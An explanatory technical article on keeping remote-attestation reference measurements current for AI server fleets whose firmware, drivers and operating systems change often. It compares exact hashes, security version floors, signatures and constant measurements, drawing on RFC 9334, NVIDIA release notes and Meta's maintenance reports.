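# Keeping Reference Measurements Current When Fleet Firmware Changes Often

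## What reference measurements are and why updates break them

Remote attestation lets one computer check what firmware and software another computer has started. As it boots, the machine being checked records a measurement of each piece of code, usually a cryptographic hash, which is a short, fixed-length number computed from a file's contents. A security chip signs the measurements, and a second computer, the verifier, compares them with a list of accepted values, called reference values or golden measurements. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published as RFC 9334 in 2023, gives examples of how attestation is used. A bank's server can refuse to transact with a machine that has not passed, and a manufacturer that ships a machine-learning model inside its devices can withhold the decryption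 key until the device passes.

This works well while the software stays the same. But a hash identifies one exact file, so every new release has a measurement that no earlier list contains. An uncompromised machine that installs the release before the verifier's list includes it will fail the check.

### From power-on to verdict

A server that trains or runs AI models has a host processor with its own boot firmware, an operating system, several GPUs, network cards, and a small controller that manages the board. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay) describes a mechanism for routers and switches that the host side of an AI server can also use.

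When a machine powers on, it first runs a small routine that has to be trusted because no earlier code could have checked it. This routine hashes the boot firmware, stores the hash in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip on the board, and then starts the firmware. The firmware does the same for the bootloader, and the bootloader for the operating system's kernel. Because each stage measures the next before launching it, the TPM holds the hash of any altered code before that code can run and try to hide the change. The TPM's record also covers security settings and the keys that the machine uses to validate its bootloader.

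The TPM keeps these hashes in a set of registers, at least eight and at most twenty-four, each with room for a single hash. Software cannot write a value of its choice into a register. It can only *extend* the register, which means that the TPM hashes the old contents together with the new measurement and stores the result. If P₀ is the starting value, H the hash function and m₁, m₂, m₃ three successive measurements, the register passes through

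P₁ = H(P₀ ‖ m₁), P₂ = H(P₁ ‖ m₂), P₃ = H(P₂ ‖ m₃),

where ‖ means "followed by". The final value depends on every measurement and on their order. Malware that starts late in the boot cannot wind the register back to a clean value, since the only way to reset it is to restart the machine and run the trusted routine again. Alongside the registers the machine keeps an ordinary log of what it measured and when. The TPM does not sign the log, but anyone can recompute the register values from it and see whether they agree.

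To check the server, the verifier sends it a fresh random number. The TPM puts that number and the register values into one package and signs it with a key that never leaves the chip. The signed package and the log are the server's evidence. The verifier then goes through a series of tests:

1. The signature is valid.
2. The random number is the one it sent, so the answer is not a recording of an older one.
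3. The log reproduces the signed register values.
4. The log entries that it considers important match reference values.

If any of these tests fails, Fedorkow and colleagues recommend not trusting the device. A legitimate update causes problems only for the fourth test. The chip still signs correctly, the random number still matches and the log is still consistent, so the first three tests pass.

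Early boot code runs once and in a fixed order, so the verifier can simply compare the final register value with a single expected one. An operating system starts its programs in an order that varies from boot to boot, so there may never be one correct final value. The verifier then has to check the log entry by entry, and one register can cover thousands of entries.

For the GPUs in an AI server, NVIDIA lists six measured items: the static hardware configuration, the firmware, the hardware's state at initialisation, its state while running, the microcode that the driver loads onto the chip, and a block of signed proprietary data. The company generates the matching reference values as part of each driver and firmware build. The GPU signs its own measurements, separately from the host's TPM. Its report covers the firmware that the driver loads but not the driver itself, as a reply in the developer-forum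 thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* points out. The driver runs on the host, so only the host's own attestation can cover it.

Network cards also report measurements, which need not be hashes. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* (CoRIM is a draft IETF file format for reference values) lists the measurements for a card called ConnectX-8, starting with a version number, a 64-byte hash of the updatable firmware and a hash of the firmware's configuration.

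RFC 9334 calls a machine like this a composite device. Each part produces its own evidence, one part collects the others' evidence and passes it on, and the verifier has to appraise all of it before it can treat the whole machine as trustworthy.

### Who does what

Birkholz and colleagues divide the work among roles. Five of them matter for keeping reference values current.

| Role | What it does | In the AI server example |
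|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence | The server, and within it each GPU or network card that signs its own measurements |
| Verifier | Compares evidence with reference values and gives a verdict | A service that the operator, a customer or an outside inspector runs |
| Reference value provider | Issues the reference values | The firmware's maker, or the operator for software it builds itself |
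| Endorser | Vouches for facts that the device cannot establish about itself | The chip maker that certifies the device's signing key |
| Relying party | Acts on the verdict | The system that assigns jobs to the server or releases a model's decryption key to it |

One organisation can hold several of these roles. For its networking products, NVIDIA describes itself as both endorser and reference value provider. In principle, an operator that builds its own operating system image and runs its own verifier can add the new hash to the list in the same step that produces the image. An outside verifier, which neither the operator nor the chip maker runs, depends on other organisations for every entry on its list.

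The person or team responsible for the verifier, called the verifier owner in RFC 9334, writes the policy for the comparison. The policy can require a measurement to equal one reference value, belong to a set of them, or fall within a range. Exact hash matching is the simplest case and the one that updates disrupt most.

Under RFC 9334, the relying party treats a machine as non-compliant until it receives a satisfactory verdict. A machine that cannot get one may lose access or privileges, be taken out of service, or be put on a repair list. A missing entry in the verifier's list can therefore take a healthy AI server out of use.

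### Reference values and endorsements

Reference values and endorsements are easy to confuse because both reach the verifier from outside the machine, and the same company often signs both. *Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS) Endorsements* (Thaler, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026) distinguishes them by what they describe. The IETF has approved this draft, which amends RFC 9334 and takes precedence where their descriptions of these terms differ.

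Reference values describe the states that a machine may or must not be in. Endorsements describe the actual state of a particular machine or class of machines. Evidence also describes actual state, but it comes from the device itself, while an endorsement comes from someone else. An item such as the boot firmware hash has only one actual value at a given moment, but it can have several reference values.

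In the GPU example, "This signing key belongs to a genuine GPU from our factory" is an endorsement. The GPU cannot prove this by sending the statement itself, because a counterfeit could send the same one. "The firmware hash may be X or Y" gives two reference values. They don't show which firmware a given GPU is running, or whether that GPU exists.

A new firmware release does not affect the first statement, since the factory's certificate for the key remains true. Some endorsements, though, are conditional. Thaler and colleagues give the example of a security certification that applies only if the serial number falls in a certain range and the firmware has a certain configuration. The endorser sets that condition, and the verifier's owner cannot change it. After an update the condition may no longer hold, and the verifier then cannot use the certification until the endorser issues a new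 statement, even if the new reference values arrived on time.

### One changed letter

According to NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), any change to a file, however small, will with very high probability produce a different hash. This makes hashes useful as reference measurements, but it is also why firmware updates break them.

For a miniature case, let an entire firmware release consist of the word "hello", and let the next release correct the first letter to a capital. In standard text encoding the two files differ by a single bit. The hash function SHA-256 gives these results, cut here to the first sixteen of their sixty-four digits:

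| Release | Contents | Hash | On the verifier's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | hello | 2cf24dba5fb0a30e… | Yes |
| 1.1 | Hello | 185f8db32271fe25… | No |

The second hash does not show that the file is nearly the same as before. If an intruder had altered the file instead, it would have a third hash, also absent from the list. A verifier that has only the list cannot distinguish the maker's correction from the intruder's implant.

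Now suppose 1,000 servers run release 1.0 and the operator updates ten of them as a trial. Those ten fail the check and the other 990 pass. If the operator replaces the old hash with the new one, the ten pass again but the 990 fail. The list therefore has to hold both hashes throughout the rollout.

Because the registers are chained, a change in m₁ changes P₁, and therefore P₂ and P₃. A verifier that has only the expected final value can detect the mismatch but cannot identify which stage caused it, so Fedorkow and colleagues suggest that makers publish the intermediate hashes too. TPM designers limit the spread by assigning different classes of code to different registers. By convention, register 0 holds measurements of the boot firmware and register 4 holds those of the operating system's loader, so an update to the loader leaves register 0 unchanged.

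A single device can also run firmware from different releases at once. NVIDIA describes a switch tray, a unit that links GPUs to one another, with separate security chips for the board controller, a programmable logic chip (FPGA), the processor's boot firmware and the switch chips. The update package for the board controller always includes an FPGA image, and the package's reference values cover both. An operator who updates only one of the two can end up with a pair that matches no single release, unless the FPGA firmware is the same in both packages. The tray's two switch chips share one set of reference values, on the assumption that they run the same firmware. NVIDIA notes that this assumption fails briefly during updates, when one chip may be ahead of the other. A verifier that holds the values for just one release will then reject one of the chips.

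### Two ways for the list to be wrong

Let R be the set of measurements on the verifier's list, and let A be the set its owner would want to accept today if fully informed about each release. Ideally, the two sets are identical. When they differ, R may include measurements that are not in A, omit measurements that are in A, or both.

A measurement that belongs to A but is missing from R causes a **false alarm**: the check fails on a machine that is running legitimate firmware and software. The ten trial servers are an example. The time from the first machine running a new release until the verifier accepts its measurement is the publication lag, and every updated machine that comes up for a check during the lag fails it. (A late list is only one of the causes of false alarms, though it is the one that updates produce by themselves.)

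A measurement that is still in R but no longer belongs to A causes a **missed detection**, meaning the check passes on a machine that should have failed. This happens when the list keeps old releases after someone has found a security flaw in them. An attacker who can put release 1.0 back on a server then has a machine with a known weakness whose hash still matches. Thaler and colleagues describe the same reversal for endorsements. An endorser may first state that a device whose firmware has hash H deserves trust, and later, after someone discovers a vulnerability, state that a device with the same hash does not. A can therefore shrink even when nobody updates anything, because people have learned something new about existing firmware. Expiry dates help only partly, because an attacker who can withhold the newer statement may still be able to present the older one before it expires.

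The verifier's owner decides where A ends. A server waiting for a security fix runs flawed but authentic firmware, and the owner may reasonably tolerate that for a week but not for a year. Fedorkow and colleagues also leave this decision to the device's owner, since attestation can show that a known package is present and unaltered, but someone still has to decide whether it is the right package.

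Fedorkow and colleagues distinguish known good, known bad and unknown configurations, and the endorsements draft allows reference values that list forbidden states. With such a list, the verifier can at least record a withdrawn release as known bad and a brand-new one as unknown. Both still fail under a policy that accepts only known-good values, but they need different responses.

Even an up-to-date list misses some attacks. If an insider plants malicious code before the maker computes and signs the reference values, the bad hash goes onto the list as a good one. Measurements taken at startup also do not cover changes that an attacker makes in memory afterwards.

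False alarms are also easier for an operator to notice than missed detections. A false alarm takes a healthy server out of service and someone asks why, while a missed detection produces no complaint because the check passes. An operator who adjusts the list only when something breaks will therefore probably keep too many entries on it.

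## Counting the measured components and how often they change

The length of a verifier's list depends partly on how many parts of a server are updated separately, and operators rarely publish that number. In June 2024, Meta reported that maintaining its GPU training clusters involved more than 30 maintenance operations, more than 50 components to update, and thousands of disruptive tasks on AI servers every day. OpsPlanner, the system that schedules such work, handled a million operations a day, though Meta does not say how many were updates or how many involved GPU servers.

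The 50 components matter more to a verifier than the million operations. Installing one firmware release on 10,000 identical servers takes at least 10,000 operations but adds only one hash to the list. The list grows with the number of different versions in service, and Meta's update process keeps several in service at once.

Meta calls its upgrade method maintenance trains. Meta takes a small group of servers out of production, applies every upgrade that is ready for them, puts them back and moves on to the next group. The other groups keep running, and the train reaches every server within a guaranteed time. Meta judged it too risky and impractical at its size to update a whole cluster in one maintenance window, as smaller operators often can. Many upgrades are therefore in progress at once, and servers in one cluster can differ for a while.

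The differences are mostly in the lower layers. Meta keeps the software inside a training job, including NVIDIA's CUDA library, the same on all of the job's servers because it can restart that software easily. Lower-level components, such as drivers and firmware, often take hours to install or need a reboot, so Meta upgrades them gradually. Attestation mainly measures drivers and firmware, so a verifier of such a fleet should normally expect mixed versions.

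More recent accounts are less specific. *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* (Hoffman and Smith, 2026) is a talk by two NVIDIA engineers at the reliability conference SREcon. They say that hardware differences are one of the main difficulties with fleets of more than 10,000 GPUs, and that cloud providers market this capacity as uniform when it is not. Makers' release notes are more useful for counts and dates.

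### Making the inventory

The DGX H100 and H200 are NVIDIA's own eight-GPU servers. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2*, from July 2026, has a version table with 26 lines, 19 for the motherboard side and 7 for the tray that holds the GPUs. The lines cover the board controller (BMC), the boot firmware (SBIOS), the GPUs' own firmware (VBIOS), the switches that link the GPUs (NVSwitch), a second management controller on the GPU tray (HMC), several security and programmable logic chips, network cards, drives and power supplies, among others. Some lines are alternatives, such as five models of drive from three makers, so no single server needs all 26.

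The table still omits the ConnectX-7 network cards, which have a separate update procedure in NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide*. It also covers only firmware, so a full inventory needs separate entries for the GPU driver, the operating system and anything the operator builds. For a rack-scale system, the inventory also has to include components outside the servers. For the GB200 NVL72, which joins 72 GPUs in one rack, NVIDIA also lists firmware for the power shelf and, for the switches, a board controller, boot firmware, logic chips and an operating system.

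An operator can check the inventory against what the machines report, for example with NVIDIA's free Fleet Intelligence service. Its software agent collects data from each server, and the service checks that drivers, firmware and BIOS settings are consistent. Reported versions can be wrong, however. NVIDIA has fixed a bug in the management software of its BlueField network cards that occasionally made a card report a component's old version for a time after a successful update. If a version looks out of date just after an update, it is safer to read it again later than to record a failure.

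Each inventory line also needs to name the firmware's issuer, which is often not the company that made the part. NVIDIA packages firmware for Samsung drives and Broadcom switches with its DGX releases. Dell's *PowerEdge* support article directs the owner of an H100 in a Dell server to Dell's website for the GPU firmware. The inventory should also record the package, because one package can change several measurements. Lenovo notes that the package for the GPU tray's management controller on its GB300 system also updates the processor and GPU firmware.

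The last thing to record is whether a part's measurement reaches the verifier and, if so, which chip signs it. A power supply's firmware, for example, may never appear in the evidence. Updating it then cannot cause a false alarm, but the verifier also has no information about it. A count of updated components, such as Meta's 50, may therefore include some that are not measured.

### How often each part changes

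The version numbers of the DGX H100 firmware releases appear to give the year and month. If so, six releases came out from April 2025 to July 2026, two to four months apart and three on average. The first of these came seven months after the previous release.

A new system release does not change every part. Compared with NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 25.06.4*, the next release, NVIDIA's *Version 25.10.1*, updated the firmware for the GPUs and their switches but not the board controller or boot firmware. NVIDIA's *Version 25.12.2* updated the board controller and boot firmware but not the GPUs or switches. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.2* updated the board controller again but not the boot firmware, and both changed in July 2026.

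The summaries at the top of these notes do not reliably show what changed. The notes for the December 2025 release include a remark that there are no boot firmware fixes, yet the boot firmware went from version 1.6.7 to 1.7.8. A verifier's owner needs to compare the version tables line by line.

| Component | Usual issuer | Versions in the five DGX releases, June 2025 to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
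| Board controller | NVIDIA on a DGX, otherwise the server's maker | 4 |
| Boot firmware | NVIDIA on a DGX, otherwise the server's maker | 3 |
| GPU tray's management controller | NVIDIA, sometimes through the server's maker | 3 |
| GPU firmware | NVIDIA, sometimes through the server's maker | 2 for the H100 and 2 for the H200 |
| GPU switch | NVIDIA | 2 |
| Intel network cards | Intel, through NVIDIA on a DGX | 1 for each model |
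| Security chips on the boards, logic chips, PCIe switches | Various, through NVIDIA on a DGX | 1 for each part |
| Operating system (DGX OS 7) | NVIDIA, or a Linux distributor or the operator on other systems | 4, counting only the newest that each release supports |

Other products can have shorter intervals. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* gives update times from version 26.07.1, which is apparently only a month older, and the new release includes security fixes for the GPU tray. Operators also cannot always wait for a convenient date. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.1* lists a fix for a GPU firmware fault that made GPUs hang after running continuously for more than 60 days.

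GPU drivers change more often than most firmware. NVIDIA maintains several numbered driver branches in parallel. According to NVIDIA's *Driver Lifecycle*, a new feature branch appears about every quarter and a production branch, meant for data centres, about every six months. Each production branch receives quarterly bug fixes and security updates for a year, and some branches are supported for three years.

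Actual releases have come more often than that. In the R580 branch, NVIDIA's *Version 580.105.08(Linux)/581.80(Windows)* (2025) came 36 days after *Version 580.95.05(Linux)/581.42(Windows)* (2025), which is dated 1 October. The branch started on 4 August 2025, and its release notes had reached version 10.0 by 15 June 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026), so a new version of the notes came out about every five weeks. New Linux drivers probably came out a little less often, since a new version of the notes need not include one.

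Driver releases can be unevenly spaced. The first driver in the R595 branch came out on 24 March 2026, and NVIDIA's *Version 595.71.05(Linux)/596.36(Windows)* (2026) followed 35 days later. NVIDIA's *Version 595.91.07(Linux)/596.86(Windows)* (2026) is dated 3 August, and another driver came out on 22 October.

Several branches can also update within days of each other. endoflife.date, a community-maintained site that tracks software support periods, lists new drivers for R615, R580 and R595 between 19 and 22 October 2026, and the first R620 driver on 4 November. A fleet using all three older branches would have needed three new sets of driver-related values within four days. NVIDIA issues about two driver updates a month on average across all its branches, according to *NVIDIA GPU Driver Updates*, Ubuntu's policy for distributing them to its users.

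We can use these intervals to estimate how many versions of a part are live (in service somewhere in the fleet) at one time. If releases come every G days and every server installs each release within T days, the number of live versions is at most T/G, rounded up, plus one for the version still running on the servers furthest behind on updates.

Meta has not published T, but in July 2025 it described hardware tests that it runs while servers are out of service for work such as firmware upgrades, and these tests cover the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days. If a rollout also takes 60 days, a driver released every 35 days has up to three live versions, and board firmware released every 90 days has up to two. Two live versions per component is therefore a reasonable assumption for firmware and slightly low for a driver. The number will be lower if an operator skips releases and higher if it leaves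 some servers on old versions.

### Separate hashes and combined hashes

Take a server with eight measured components, each with two live versions. If the verifier receives a separate hash for each component, it needs 8 × 2 = 16 reference values. If the server combines all eight into one hash, every mixture of old and new versions gives a different result, and there can be 2⁸ = 256 of them. In general, when component i has vᵢ live versions,

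separate hashes need v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ values, and a combined hash needs up to v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ.

With three live versions of everything, the totals are 24 and 6,561.

A TPM's chained boot register combines the hashes of the components measured into it, so each component with two live versions doubles the number of possible final values. Eight such components loaded in a fixed order give 256 possible values. If they could also load in any order, the count would be 256 × 8!, or about ten million.

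Spreading the measurements over several registers reduces the number considerably.

| Grouping of the eight components | Reference values needed |
|---|---|
| One register for all eight | 2⁸ = 256 |
| Two registers, four components in each | 2 × 2⁴ = 32 |
| Four registers, two components in each | 4 × 2² = 16 |
| Eight separate hashes | 8 × 2 = 16 |

A verifier that receives the boot log can look up each entry separately, so it needs only 16 values even with a single register. A verifier that knows the 16 component hashes and their order can also calculate all 256 final values itself almost instantly. The 256 values become a burden when the provider supplies only final register values, because someone then has to produce and sign a value for each combination. An operator that records its values from a known-good machine has to boot one in every combination.

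A fleet will rarely reach the maximum of 256 combinations. Suppose the eight new versions come out on eight different days, and every server that a maintenance train visits receives everything released so far. A server can then have none of the new versions, only the first, the first two, and so on up to all eight, which makes nine combinations. But Meta lets long-running upgrades take several cycles and automatically drops an upgrade that fails, and either can leave servers with combinations outside these nine.

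The DGX H100 releases give a more realistic case. From June 2025 to July 2026 the board controller, the boot firmware, the GPU tray's controller, the H100's firmware and the GPU switch had 4, 3, 3, 2 and 2 versions. Listed separately, that is 14 values. A combined hash would have 5 values if every server always installed complete releases, and up to 144 if the parts could drift apart. (These parts would not all share one register in practice, since the GPUs sign their own measurements.)

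Compatibility rules exclude some mixtures. The R595 driver of August 2026 will not start on certain GPUs of the H100's generation if their firmware is older than a stated version, so no working server can pair that driver with the older firmware. Separate hashes do not capture such rules, so a verifier that checks each component on its own also accepts untested mixtures unless its policy specifies which versions belong together.

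### Variants and configurations

The count so far assumes that every server is the same model, but few fleets are that uniform. The July 2026 release has one GPU firmware version for the H100 and another for the H200, so a fleet with both needs twice as many GPU firmware values. The same release lists four TPM firmware versions, and Dell and DGX servers have different board controller firmware. With separate hashes, the values for each variant add to the total, but with a combined hash they multiply it, except where two variants never occur in the same machine.

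Settings also matter. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists supported combinations of GPU firmware, driver, form factor and confidential-computing mode, a group of settings that shield a customer's data from the machine's operator. A virtual machine's configuration can also change its measurement, and Google signs values for each configuration.

A single firmware release can change both code and settings. The July 2026 boot firmware for the DGX H100 adds a newer Microsoft certificate to the keys that the server uses to validate its bootloader. The TPM records those keys separately from the firmware, so a server that adopts the new certificate will report two changed measurements after one update. A verifier updated with only the new firmware hash would raise a false alarm about the changed keys.

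A device can need far fewer reference values if it hashes its settings separately from its firmware. A network card with two live firmware versions and ten permitted configurations needs 2 × 10 = 20 values if one hash covers both firmware and configuration. NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 reports separate hashes for them, so it would need 2 + 10 = 12, provided the configuration hashes stay the same from one version to the next. A new firmware release then adds one value instead of ten.

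## Choosing what the verifier checks: exact hashes, version floors or signatures

Even with separate hashes, a verifier that matches exact values needs a new entry for every release of every measured part. Three other rules need fewer updates because they check something that changes less often than the file. The verifier can require a minimum security version number (SVN), a counter that firmware makers typically raise only when they fix a security flaw. It can accept any file signed by its maker. Or it can check a measurement that leaves out the changing code, so the value stays the same after an update.

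Suppose a maker's release 1.1 has SVN 4. Someone finds a security flaw in it, and the maker fixes the flaw in release 1.2, which has SVN 5. A month later, release 1.3 corrects some ordinary bugs and keeps SVN 5. The verifier's owner has adopted 1.2 and dropped 1.1, but has not yet heard of 1.3. The four rules then give these results:

| Firmware on the server | Exact hash | SVN of 5 or more | Maker's signature | Constant measurement |
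|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1, with the flaw | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| 1.2, with the fix | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 1.3, not yet on the list | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 1.2 with a hidden addition, signed by the maker | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 1.2 with an intruder's change, unsigned | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |

The results in the SVN column hold only if the machine checks the maker's signature before it starts any firmware. Without that check, an intruder could write any number into an altered file. The looser rules avoid the false alarm on release 1.3, but they also let the signed addition through.

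### Exact hashes

To avoid false alarms under this rule, the provider has to send the new hash before the first machine starts the release. VPSBG, a small hosting company, says it intends to notify customers at least seven days before it changes the firmware of its virtual machines, and to send them the firmware file, its hash, the exact source code version and build details. The new firmware takes effect only when the customer's machine reboots.

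A customer who has the source code can rebuild the firmware, confirm that the result has the same hash, and read the code behind it. If the firmware is proprietary, the hash identifies a file that the verifier may have no way to examine. An exact hash still limits what a maker can do unnoticed. If every customer receives the same list of hashes, a special version for one operator will have a hash that isn't on it.

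Microsoft's *Claim sets* lists what its Azure attestation service can check about an enclave, a program that an Intel processor runs in protected memory. Customers can check a hash of the enclave's code, a hash of its author's public key, or its security version number (SVN). For code that changes often, Microsoft recommends checking the author's key instead of the code hash, since even a trivial change to the code alters its hash.

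### Security version floors

With a version floor, most releases require no message to the verifier. The verifier needs a new minimum only when the maker has raised the security version number (SVN) and the verifier's owner decides to enforce the increase. Firmware that passes is at least as new as the fix that prompted the maker to raise the SVN to that minimum.

Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* shows how often a floor can rise. Intel numbers each increase in the security level it expects of SGX, which isolates enclaves, and TDX, which isolates whole virtual machines. Number 17 dates from February 2024 and number 21 from February 2026, so the floor rose four times in two years.

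Intel publishes a new floor as "early" at disclosure and makes it "standard" twelve months later. According to Intel's *SGX Attestation Technical Details*, enforcing the floor immediately could deny service to a large share of users, because many would not have updated their machines yet. A verifier can also request any level between the two by number, according to Scott_R_Intel's post on Intel's customer forum, *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*.

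The standard floor is the default, so an owner who never changes the setting gets a year's delay. Level 21, which contains TDX fixes that Intel disclosed on 10 February 2026, becomes the standard on 10 February 2027. Until then, a verifier on the default setting does not require those fixes. An owner can also write a grace period into the policy, which Intel describes as a check of the platform's status, the date of its security level, and the security advisories involved.

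A version floor can be wrong. Scott_R_Intel reported in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update* that Intel's service had been "over-enforcing" its early floor since mid-May 2025. Some machines needed new boot firmware to get the best result, when a microcode update loaded by the operating system should have been enough. Intel planned a correction for August. In the meantime, a verifier using that floor could give a worse result to machines whose operators had done everything necessary.

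The right minimum versions can also be hard to find. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* lists eight notices for its confidential virtual machines between February 2024 and August 2026, and only one gives the minimum versions that a verifier should require. That notice, from February 2025, sets minimums of 4 for the bootloader of AMD's security processor, 24 for its firmware and 219 for the microcode. A sample report in Microsoft's *Attestation in Confidential containers on Azure Container Instances*, issued in March 2023, has 3, 8 and 115, so it would fail all three checks, assuming the same generation of processor. In most of the other notices, Google says it has already applied the fix and customers don't need to do anything. A customer who wants to check this has to look for the numbers in AMD's or Intel's advisories.

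A floor cannot distinguish between releases that have the same SVN. Releases 1.2 and 1.3 both have SVN 5, and so does the version with the hidden addition. The maker also decides what counts as a security fix. Scott_R_Intel writes only that the number "may be incremented" when a microcode update addresses a security issue. When the number does rise, the processor can help enforce it by rejecting new microcode with an SVN lower than the current one.

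### Signatures

Under a signature rule, the verifier stores the maker's public key or a hash of it, and new releases need no message. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* describes enclaves for which the customer can choose either this rule or an exact hash for the same software. One register holds a hash of the program's image, and another holds a hash of the certificate that signed it. Rebuilding the program changes only the first hash, so a rule based on the certificate keeps working.

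A verifier that checks signatures needs maintenance when the signing key changes. Microsoft tells customers to accept both the old and new keys before anyone installs software signed with the new one, and to drop the old key afterwards. If they do this in the wrong order, every updated machine fails verification at once.

A signature shows who approved the code, but not which of the approved files is running. Release 1.1's signature stays valid after the flaw becomes public. *Runtime Integrity Monitoring*, in the documentation for the open-source verifier Keylime, warns that signatures, unlike hashes, do not protect against downgrades or renamed files. A maker may also sign several products with one key, so Microsoft lets customers check a product number as well. A signed enclave can also run in debug mode, which exposes its memory, so the policy needs a separate condition to exclude debug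 mode.

The signature rule adds less for AI chips than it may seem to. NVIDIA's H100 already verifies that its firmware is signed before running it, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes, and its attestation report builds on that check. A verifier that checks only whether NVIDIA signed the firmware mostly confirms that a genuine GPU has done its own check.

### Signing the files of an operating system

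An operating system is harder to cover with signatures than a single firmware image because it has thousands of files, and installing an update can run scripts that change the system's settings. Linux can record a hash of each file before loading it, but the verifier then needs a list of all those hashes in advance. Ozga, Le Quoc and Fetzer consider this list difficult to prepare because the final configuration depends on the order of installation and nobody can predict when security updates will come.

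An earlier proposal was to put a signature for every file into the software packages, so that the verifier would need only the signer's key. Linux distributions would have had to change how they build packages, and the idea did not win enough support. It also left the installation scripts unsolved. Ozga, Le Quoc and Fetzer (2021), in *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system*, avoided both problems with a trusted repository that sits between the distribution and the servers. It prepares each package as follows:

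1. The repository reads the package index from several mirrors and accepts a version only if a majority agree on it. A few compromised mirrors therefore cannot pass off an old, vulnerable package as the latest one.
2. It verifies the original package and unpacks it.
3. It rewrites the installation script so that the result is predictable, and works out what the affected configuration files will contain.
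4. It signs the package's files and the predicted configuration files, and then repacks everything.

A server installs these packages as it would from an ordinary mirror. The kernel records each file's signature beside its hash in the measurement log, and the verifier checks the signature with the repository's public key. The repository runs in an SGX enclave and generates its signing key there, so that even the machine's administrator cannot read the key.

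User accounts show how the prediction works. Many packages create a user or group when they are installed, which adds a line to the system's account files. Two servers with the same packages can have these lines in different orders, so the files' hashes differ. The repository scans every package for accounts it might create, and makes each installation script create all of them in one fixed order. The account files are then the same on every server, whatever its owner installs.

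Ozga and colleagues examined the 11,581 packages in the two main collections of Alpine Linux, a small distribution popular for security. About 97.6% had no installation scripts. Of the 278 that did, 225 changed the system in ways that would make a verifier reject it, mostly by creating accounts. The repository can prepare all but 28 packages, or 99.76%. One exception is a mail program that generates a random key during installation, so no one can predict its configuration file. Others are alternative command shells, which the researchers deliberately excluded. They also found two packages that created an account with an empty password.

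They measured the cost on Dell servers:

| Measure | Without the repository or enclave | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Total size of all packages | 3,000 MB | 3,110 MB |
| Average time to install an update | 110 ms | 141 ms |
| Time to prepare all packages, outside and inside the enclave | 9.5 minutes | 13.6 minutes |

Half of the packages took 11 milliseconds or less to prepare, and the slowest took 30 seconds. Preparing a typical package took 1.18 times as long inside the enclave as outside it, and the largest packages, which exceeded the enclave's protected memory, took up to 1.96 times as long. Setting up the repository from nothing took about 30 minutes, including downloads. Later updates should take much less time, since the repository processes only the packages that have changed. Even with nine mirrors on several continents, agreeing on the current index took about 2.2 seconds.

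These delays are negligible compared with a rollout that lasts days or weeks. But the tests covered preparing and installing packages, not false alarms in a working fleet over months of updates, and the prototype supports only Alpine's package format. Ozga and colleagues also assume that the distribution's developers and build systems are honest, and the repository will sign any malicious code that they let through. The majority vote keeps old packages from reaching a server as new ones, but files signed last year still have valid signatures. To reject those files, a verifier also needs a version floor or a list of withdrawn versions.

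### Google's constant boot register

Google's confidential virtual machines use the fourth rule. Each has a virtual TPM, whose register for boot firmware (PCR0) records a firmware version number, currently 2, and a code for the technology that protects the machine's memory. Google leaves out the hash of the complete firmware file. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents* explains that every new virtual machine starts with the latest firmware, and a full hash would disrupt attestation even when Google had changed only its build tools.

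PCR0 then stays the same through reboots and updates for the life of a virtual machine, but it may differ between virtual machines, even those made from the same image.

With this design, a verifier cannot learn from PCR0 which firmware build is running or whether someone has altered it. The version recorded in PCR0 can also differ from the SVN of the firmware in use, because a virtual machine receives the newest firmware when it resets but keeps its old PCR0 value, according to Google Cloud's *Verify a Confidential VM instance's firmware*.

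On machines with Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, the processor fills this gap by measuring the virtual firmware at launch, and the measurement changes when the firmware does. For each build, Google signs a file containing the expected measurements, the SVN and a hash of the firmware. A verifier can look up the file by the measurement it receives, then download the firmware and check its hash. Customers can use PCR0 if they only want to avoid disruption, or the hardware measurement if they need to know the exact build.

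Google offers these signed files only for TDX and SEV-SNP. Its virtual machine with an H100 GPU uses TDX, but Google Cloud's *Release notes* show that the newer g4-standard-48, which has an RTX PRO 6000 GPU, uses an older AMD technology, so a verifier cannot use this method to identify the firmware on that machine.

PCR7 records the secure boot settings, including the keys trusted to approve boot software, but not the software itself. Two images signed with the same key give the same PCR7 value, so checking that value works like a signature rule. The value changes when the keys change, as with the new Microsoft certificate in the July 2026 boot firmware for the DGX H100.

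The verifier cannot apply any of the four rules if it cannot read the evidence. In October 2025 a firmware update moved Google's SEV-SNP machines from version 3 of AMD's attestation report to version 4, and Google Cloud warned that software written for the old format might break.

### When the maker's approval is not enough

Looser rules need fewer updates but accept more firmware versions. As a rough example, suppose a part has a release every 35 days and its maker raises the SVN every six months, about as often as Intel does. Over two years, an exact list needs about 21 new hashes, a floor needs four new numbers, and a signature rule needs no updates unless the key changes.

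The exact hash list needs to accept only the two or three versions in service. If the verifier enforces a version floor immediately, it will accept five or six releases by the time the floor next rises, but if it enforces the floor a year late, it will accept about 16. The signature rule accepts all 21 releases and every earlier release signed with the same key.

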